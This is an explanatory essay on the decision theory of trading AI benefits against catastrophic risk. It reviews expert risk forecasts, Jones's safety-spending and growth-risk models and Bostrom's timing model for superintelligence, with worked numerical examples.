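# How much expected AI capability to give up as insurance against catastrophe

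## What is being given up, and against what danger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could bring large benefits, such as faster medical research and higher living standards, but many of the people who build it think it could also cause a catastrophe. Companies and governments can make a catastrophe less likely by putting more work into safety, developing AI more slowly, or not building the most dangerous systems at all. People lose something with each option, because some benefits come late or never. How much to give up is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

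People often compare spending on AI safety to buying fire insurance, which householders pay for every year and don't consider wasted, even though they usually get nothing back. But an insurer pays out after a fire, and nobody could compensate humanity for its extinction. Safety spending is closer to buying a sprinkler system because it has to make the catastrophe less likely. If it doesn't, it is worth nothing, however bad the catastrophe would be.

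### Three ways of paying

The most familiar way for a developer to give up capability is to divert researchers, computing power and money from making its systems more capable to making them safe. The performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system safe is called its safety tax. A whole society can also divert resources to safety. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what share of national income should go towards reducing the danger. People in the model divide their income between consumption and efforts to make extinction less likely. Nothing they do slows AI down, so they give up only consumption.

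Delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) means giving up whatever it would have done for people in the intervening years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to put it off until 2040. The group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. If nobody does safety research or prepares institutions during the delay, the same danger arrives later.

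A third option is to stop below the level of capability at which the danger is thought to begin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. The world would go without any capability above that level while the treaty held. The halt is meant to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so the length of the delay is unknown. The treaty also depends on an estimate of where the dangerous level lies, and if the estimate is too high, the treaty would allow the dangerous advances it is meant to prevent.

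### Risk, ambiguity and the tail

The danger is a tail catastrophe, an outcome that is unlikely on most estimates but vastly worse than the others, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The name refers to the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution. Such an outcome can matter a great deal to a decision because it can greatly lower the expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 1% chance of losing something worth £1 million lowers the expected value by £10,000.

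That calculation needs probabilities. Decision theorists call a situation risky when people know the probabilities, as they do with a fair die, and ambiguous when people are unsure of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why AI is an ambiguous case by comparing it with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug may harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and how it affects the patient. The regulator still has to find out how often the drug causes it, and trials can supply enough cases for a statistical estimate.

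Catastrophes from the most capable AI systems offer no such cases. Carpenter and colleagues go further, arguing that analysts cannot even list all the events they would need to assign probabilities to. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who works only from the historical record misses the second and third groups. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They expect this to restrain alarm as well as complacency, since an implausible story tends to look less likely once someone has to spell out its steps. The exercise would reduce the number of catastrophes that nobody has thought of, but some would always remain.

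### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members answered questions for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

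Progress might turn out slow simply because the technology proved harder than expected. A deliberate slowdown would work differently, so the difference between the 2% and 10% forecasts does not show how much it would reduce the danger. In the panel's written reasons, which are more useful here, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the danger by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow to that size, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

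Estimates of the risk depend heavily on the threshold. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Even the 10% threshold only loosely fits the idea of a tail catastrophe, because it includes disasters that humanity would survive and excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

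*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides a larger but older body of opinion. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

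Those medians hide most of the disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the answers of the 1,321 researchers in that survey who estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. An expected-value calculation that uses the mean therefore assumes a risk about three times as large as one that uses the median.

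Kauk also put the question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the danger. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

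Forecasters without a background in AI have tended to give lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger, to see whether discussion would narrow the gap. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Disagreement over questions that would be settled by 2030 explained little of this difference, so a few more years of evidence may leave much of the dispute unresolved.

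Prominent individuals disagree even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects their estimates of "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people giving these estimates count only extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has estimated 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

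Estimates of the danger drew wide attention in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI will kill all humans in the next decade at over 10%, as reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that such a figure sounds scientific although no data support it. That fairly describes where the figure comes from, but it is no reason to put the chance at zero. A company that carries on at full speed is also relying on a view of how large the danger is.

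Surveys that do not ask for a probability give a different impression. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, is based on asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers suggested that existential threat was not the main concern. This is compatible with the other surveys, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about false information, which is already a problem.

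Researchers can think AI is very dangerous and still expect large benefits from it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. In the same survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show how far opinion has moved.

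### A worked example

An invented case makes the trade-off easier to see. Its numbers are an illustration and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose a society can develop AI at full speed, develop it more slowly, or stop. If no catastrophe occurs, full speed is worth 100 points, slower development 90, and stopping 40, since a society that stops still has the AI that already exists. A catastrophe is worth 0 whichever option the society chose. The society has an optimistic and a pessimistic model of the danger, and gives the optimistic one a 90% chance of being right.

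| | Full speed | Slower | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if no catastrophe | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Value if catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of catastrophe, optimistic model (90% weight) | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pessimistic model (10% weight) | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Average chance of catastrophe | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Expected value | 95.2 | 88.7 | 40 |
| Capability lost | 0 | 10 | 60 |
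| Premium | 0 | 6.5 | 55.2 |

The average chance of catastrophe at full speed is 0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. That leaves a 95.2% chance of getting 100 points, for an expected value of 95.2. The pessimistic model contributes 3 of the 4.8 percentage points with only a tenth of the weight, just as a few very high answers pulled up the researchers' mean.

The last two rows measure different losses. Capability lost is how much capability the society misses out on if all goes well, which is 10 points for going slower. The premium is the expected value it gives up by choosing a safer option over the one with the highest expected value. For slower development the premium is 6.5 points, because the lower chance of catastrophe offsets about 3.5 of the 10 points lost. Stopping loses 60 points, and the lower chance of catastrophe offsets only 4.8 of them, which leaves a premium of 55.2.

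Caution does not always carry a premium. If the society were certain of the pessimistic model, full speed would have an expected value of 70 and slower development 85.5. Going slower would still mean giving up 10 points of capability, but there would be no premium because it would have the higher expected value. This holds whenever the weight on the pessimistic model is above roughly 36%. Many arguments about slowing AI are about how much weight that model should get.

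Other disagreements are about the stakes. The scale in the example puts a catastrophe only 40 points below stopping, and stopping 60 points below success at full speed. Anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse than going without further AI will reject that scale. At the original weights, full speed and slower development would tie if a catastrophe were worth −190 instead of 0, and slower development would score higher if it were worth any less.

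People who accept every number in the table can still choose differently if they use different decision rules. Someone who maximises expected value takes the option with the highest average and never gives up expected value for insurance. Someone who plans for the worst case (maximin) takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone who uses robust control takes the option that does best if the probability model is wrong in a harmful direction, with a penalty limiting how wrong they assume it to be. Someone who keeps a safety margin estimates where the danger begins and stops some distance before it.

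## How much would cost-benefit analysis spend to lower the risk?

Under cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth taking if its benefits exceed its costs, measured in the same units. When outcomes are uncertain, this is a way of maximising expected value. For AI, it can set a limit on how much capability or money to give up for a given reduction in risk.

### The break-even rule

In the worked example, going slower lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 4.8% to 1.4%, but it also lowered capability by 10 points, which was too much. To find the largest loss of capability that would have been worth accepting, let V be the value of success at full speed and −K the value of a catastrophe. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe at full speed, p₁ the chance with more caution, and L the capability lost by being more cautious.

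Full speed has an expected value of (1 − p₀)V − p₀K. The cautious option has an expected value of (1 − p₁)(V − L) − p₁K, because the society misses the lost capability only if it avoids the catastrophe. The two are equal when

L = (p₀ − p₁)(V + K) / (1 − p₁)

A society that maximises expected value should accept any loss below this limit and refuse any above it. V + K is the difference in value between success and catastrophe, so the limit is roughly the fall in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by that difference. Dividing by 1 − p₁ raises the limit slightly, but this step is unnecessary if people bear the loss whether or not catastrophe occurs, as they do with money spent in advance.

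With K at 0, the limit is 0.034 × 100 / 0.986, or 3.4 points, which is less than the 10 points the slower option gives up. With K at 190, the limit is exactly 10 points, which is why the two options tied at that value. Stopping altogether gives up another 50 points to remove only the remaining 1.4% risk, so it becomes the best option only when K is above about 3,480.

The limit also depends on which model of the danger is right. With K at 0, the limit is about 1 point if the optimistic model is certain to be right and 26 points if the pessimistic one is.

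### Putting a price on the stakes

The rule needs a figure for how bad a catastrophe would be, and the 190 in the example was invented. Economists who study safety rules usually start from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use roughly that figure when they set safety rules.

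Some of the evidence comes from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Readers discussing *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, disagreed about what that pay shows. One accepted that risky work pays more but doubted that the difference reveals how workers value their lives. Another said that people may have little choice of job and what they will accept depends on their income.

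Applying the figure to AI also takes it well beyond the small risks it was estimated from. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American's share of a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces). Few people could pay that at once, but Jones points out that it buys protection for the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it makes sense to spread the payment. Over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year, if the money removes the whole risk.

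### Jones's model

Jones builds a model around this calculation in a March 2025 draft written at Stanford. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) discloses that he is on leave from Stanford and has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026. According to the author note in the article's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来*, Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proofs. That was long after the draft on safety spending, so the job does not explain the draft's results.

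People in the model divide their income between consumption and safety. They face a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of a period of about ten years, and if they survive it, they enjoy the rest of their lives. Everyone spends the same share of income on safety, and the more they spend, the lower the risk.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Suppose people raise their safety spending by 1%. This costs them 1% of what they were already spending, and it gains them the fall in the risk multiplied by the value of a life. Setting the cost equal to the gain produces Jones's condition:

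safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones finds it plausible that this is at least 0.01%, which would take a risk of 1% down to 0.9999%. He uses a risk of 1% over the next two decades. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of consumption, or about $1,000 a person.

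We can't use this rough figure to decide whether to spend anything at all, because the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people already spend. Jones therefore specifies how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline case, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. His later slides explain that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would reduce it only to 0.625%, because each additional dollar does less. Each dollar people give up also matters more to them as their consumption falls.

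With these assumptions, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 | 0.93% |
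| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, because less money is needed to remove most of the removable risk. Only the last row gives any weight to people not yet born. Jones wants to show that concern for people alive now is enough to justify large sums, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach the same conclusion.

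Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs where it was zero fell to about 13%.

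These shares reflect the ranges Jones chose and are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile. A government that doesn't know which run matches its situation would have to choose one budget by comparing how different amounts perform across all the runs, and the average isn't necessarily the right choice.

The best amount to spend on safety is zero when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected harm. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline case prevents about $3 worth. That falls to 60 cents if either the effectiveness of the spending or the removable share of the risk is five times smaller. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%. That is close to the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, so on Jones's other assumptions they would be right to spend nothing.

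### Do the totals add up?

The recommended sums look too high given the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' income, or roughly $134,000 per person, and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, a reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, so the programme would cost four times as much as it saves.

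The discrepancy seems to come from how the March 2025 draft treats time. Jones values a person's remaining life at about 120 times one year's consumption, after allowing for age and discounting, but compares it with spending that lasts ten years. That value is only about 12 times ten years' consumption. With the lower multiple, the first dollar spent in the baseline case prevents less than 50 cents' worth of harm, and the best amount to spend is zero. The rough figure of 1.8% represents $1,000 a person over the whole period, which is only about 0.18% of consumption a year if spread over ten years. The simulations use the same comparison, so their averages are probably too high.

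After this correction, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, safety spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk was the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, although they asked about the long run and Jones assumes the risk occurs within about a decade. Jones had argued that even a 1% risk was enough to justify spending, so the correction makes the result much more sensitive to the disputed estimates of the danger.

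### Airbags and the price of 1% of GDP

People usually cite Jones for a more modest claim, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety. He repeats it for most of the cases he considers in the abstract of the published version. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he put the sum at more than $310 billion and said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

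The economist Justin Wolfers brought the argument to a wider audience in September 2026 with his essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026) repeats the argument. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $50 billion. Wolfers thinks people should treat AI safety the same way, and he takes the figure of 1% of GDP from Jones.

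Like the comparison with fire insurance, the airbag comparison explains why people pay for protection they may never use, but it does less to support a particular budget. Researchers can estimate how many lives airbags save because cars with and without them crash every day, while nobody has comparable evidence for AI safety spending.

A break-even calculation shows how effective the spending would have to be, without requiring an estimate of how effective it would be. One per cent of GDP is about $860 a person. With a life valued at $10 million, a year of such spending breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 0.009 percentage points. Ten years of it would have to lower the chance by about 0.09 points, for instance from 1% to 0.91%. Jones's baseline assumptions imply a fall of only about 0.03 points, which would not be enough.

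Someone who expects safety research to work much better than that can reasonably support the full 1%. The calculation also leaves out people in other countries, who would benefit too if American spending made extinction less likely. In his slides, Jones suggests a smaller budget of a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. One year of that spending would need to lower the risk by about 0.003 percentage points to justify its cost.

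These thresholds are low enough that a sceptic has to argue either that the danger is tiny or that the money would achieve almost nothing. The second argument is not easy to dismiss, because Jones chose his effectiveness figures for illustration and did not estimate them from past safety research. He ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective, and without an answer it is hard to tell whether the hundredth billion dollars would buy anything useful.

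### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also supports large budgets by pointing to what people gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might seem reasonable.

Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think the 4% people gave up was the right amount. A model he built with two colleagues in 2020 suggested that people would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely. But that figure assumes the same value of life, so it adds little independent support.

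The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, raises a further difficulty. Covid-19 was killing identifiable people, and the costs of responding to it were fairly clear, whereas both the danger from AI and the benefits of spending to reduce it are more speculative. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, although its trends are more predictable than AI's and its disasters more concrete. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting and preventing climate change. That range includes Jones's 1%, but it shows only that a country can sustain spending on this scale against a long-term threat.

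Lashkari also questions whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Estimates based on the value of a statistical life count only deaths, so they leave out whatever else people would lose if humanity had no future, and the harm from a catastrophe in which people survive but lose control of their society. For anyone who cares about those losses, the estimated stakes are too low, and neither loss has a market price that could be used to correct them.

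### Money spent and capability given up

Jones's model leaves the pace of AI development fixed, which is a fair approximation for some safety work. A government could pay for more research into how AI systems work without asking any company to delay a product.

Other precautions would reduce AI capability as well as cost money. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect AI development itself. The possible strategies in Jones's slides include slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems for purposes such as medical research. Either could sacrifice benefits worth far more than the government would spend on it, and the model doesn't include that loss.

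In the worked example, suppose that 2 of the 10 points lost by going slower were safety spending and the other 8 were benefits that arrived late or never. With K at 0, the break-even limit is 3.4 points. An analyst who counted only the spending would recommend going slower, but counting the full loss would reverse that recommendation.

Wolfers's producer raised the same problem with him, observing that a car drives just as well with airbags and asking whether safety measures would make AI "drive any worse". In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) considers a related worry, that slowing down could ruin the investments on which much of the American economy now depends. He is willing to accept that outcome because, he argues, the money invested so far amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, while the possible gains and losses from AI could run to quadrillions of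 dollars or more.

That is a good reply to investors, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, because the potential benefits are also very large. Wolfers also expects powerful AI to bring longer, healthier lives and much less drudgery. A slowdown would delay those benefits, and some people would die before receiving them. Jones left that trade-off out of his spending model because he had examined it in a separate 2024 paper on how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

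## How much risk would it accept to get the benefits sooner?

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) assumes that nobody can pay to make AI safer. People can choose only whether to use it and for how long, so avoiding the danger means giving up the benefits.

### Growth with a yearly risk of extinction

In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year over the past 150 years, so 10% is a generous assumption. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. When people switch the AI off, growth and danger both end, and they keep the standard of living they have reached.

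Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. At that value, a 1% chance of death is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. A year of AI brings a 10% gain, so people should run it. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and they would give up more dollars to stay alive. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the risk then costs as much as the growth is worth. In symbols, they stop when

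v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If δ were 2%, the risk would cost 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never switch the AI on.

How long v takes to rise from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half its earlier level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

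| γ | Best time to run AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If γ is 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, they should stop when they are 57% richer. The results differ so much because a γ above 1 limits how good consumption can make a life. On Jones's scale, death is worth 0 and a year at today's American living standards is worth 6. More consumption can raise that to at most 7 if γ is 2, or 6.5 if γ is 3, so people have far less to gain from growth than they would lose from extinction.

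This also changes the result of the worked example. Suppose full speed would make people 55 times richer and slower development 20 times richer. With a γ of 1, these outcomes are worth 10 and 9 on Jones's scale, the same ratio as the example's 100 and 90 points. With a γ of 2, they are worth 6.98 and 6.95. Going slower would then lose less than 0.5% of the value of success, well under the break-even limit of 3.4%, so it would be the better choice.

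Jones assumes that all growth stops when people switch the AI off, which makes switching it off look worse than it would be. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year to the model. With γ just above 1, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. The change is smaller in most of Houlden's other cases.

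Houlden also lets people pause before they start, so that safety researchers can lower the yearly risk. He assumes that AI brings 30% growth and that a six-month pause reduces the risk from 1% a year to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when γ was low and either people discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction. It raised the value of the future by up to 3.27% in some cases and lowered it by around 0.4% in others. When Houlden let people choose the length of the pause, he found few cases in which any pause was worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported an error in that part of his code, and correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses he had missed.

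### When AI also reduces deaths

Jones also considers a single, permanent choice between using AI and never using it. All the danger comes at the start. If people survive, growth rises from 2% a year to 10% or, in the extreme case that economists call a singularity, consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people should accept.

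| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. With a γ of 2, infinite wealth raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7. People who would otherwise stay at today's living standards forever should accept up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction for that gain. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

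The ceiling on consumption doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because the added years can be as good as the earlier ones. Jones says that deaths from ordinary causes and deaths from extinction are "in the same units", so fewer of one can directly make up for more of the other. He discounts the future by 1% a year, which makes a life expectancy of 100 years worth 50 years now and one of 200 years worth about 67. Risking the shorter life to get the longer one therefore breaks even at a 25% chance of death, which accounts for most of the 26.5% and 29% in the table.

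Anyone with a γ of 2 or more should therefore care much less about how fast AI would make the economy grow than about whether it would make people live longer. They should also ask whether less dangerous AI could provide the same medicine. In Jones's model it could not, because people must accept or refuse the technology as a whole.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction, bases his whole argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal heart condition, whereas people who want to stop its development often compare it to Russian roulette.

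He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years as long as

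x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The general form also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)

A person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life is q₀ and q₁ in the same two cases. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so a life expectancy of 40 years gives an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, and one of 1,400 years gives an m₁ of 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. Not launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁, and the two are equal at the threshold.

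If life after a launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life were also twice as good.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Discounting future years by 3% a year has the same effect on the formula as adding 3 percentage points to both death rates. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

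### How long to wait for safety

A patient who may die on the operating table might wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom likewise adds safety research to his model, which reduces the chance of a failed launch by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would lose as much as it gains. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best delay shows that this happens when the risk has fallen to

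p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. People who discount the future add their discount rate to the bottom of the fraction, so they wait for a lower risk.

Bostrom's tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk at start, no discounting | 20%, discounted at 3% | 50%, no discounting | 50%, discounted at 3% | 80%, no discounting | 80%, discounted at 3% |
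|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

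The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. It can also be short when progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year. Waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived a launch. Their total loss from waiting is greater than everyone else's total gain. The best delay is longest between these extremes, when safety progress is slow but the yearly drop in risk still outweighs the loss from deaths.

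Discounting makes the delays longer, especially when progress is slow. People who discount care less about the centuries they could gain and more about the next few decades, which a failed launch would take from them. Discounting can instead shorten the delays if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The delays look modest partly because Bostrom's rule lets people launch while the danger is still high. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 9.4 years and then accept an 18.6% chance that everyone dies. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but more people would die before it happened.

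Bostrom thinks safety research would go faster once researchers had the finished system to study. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This would work only if researchers could study the system safely and its developers were willing to wait while competitors caught up. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

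### Does the benefit depend on superintelligence?

Almost all the gain in Bostrom's calculation comes from the extra 1,360 years. He regards 1,400 years as cautious because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers. He also points out that even a 20-year gain would justify a substantial risk if the only alternative were never to launch.

The size of the gain matters much more when people can delay the launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay would be 8 months if a successful launch gave people a life expectancy of 1,400 years, but almost 11 years if it gave them only 60.

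People might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could justify waiting much longer. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a launch, since most of them could expect to live to see it. He treats this as a special case and does not estimate how likely it is. His main calculations keep the death rate at today's level until the launch, so they leave out any medical progress before then, including progress from less capable AI. Including even a moderate chance of such progress would lengthen the best delays.

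The models also assume that death is the worst possible result of a failed launch. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a failure, which would make it less bad than he assumes. But survivors might live under permanent oppression, and anyone who thinks that would be worse than death should accept less risk than the formulas allow.

### Who bears the risk?

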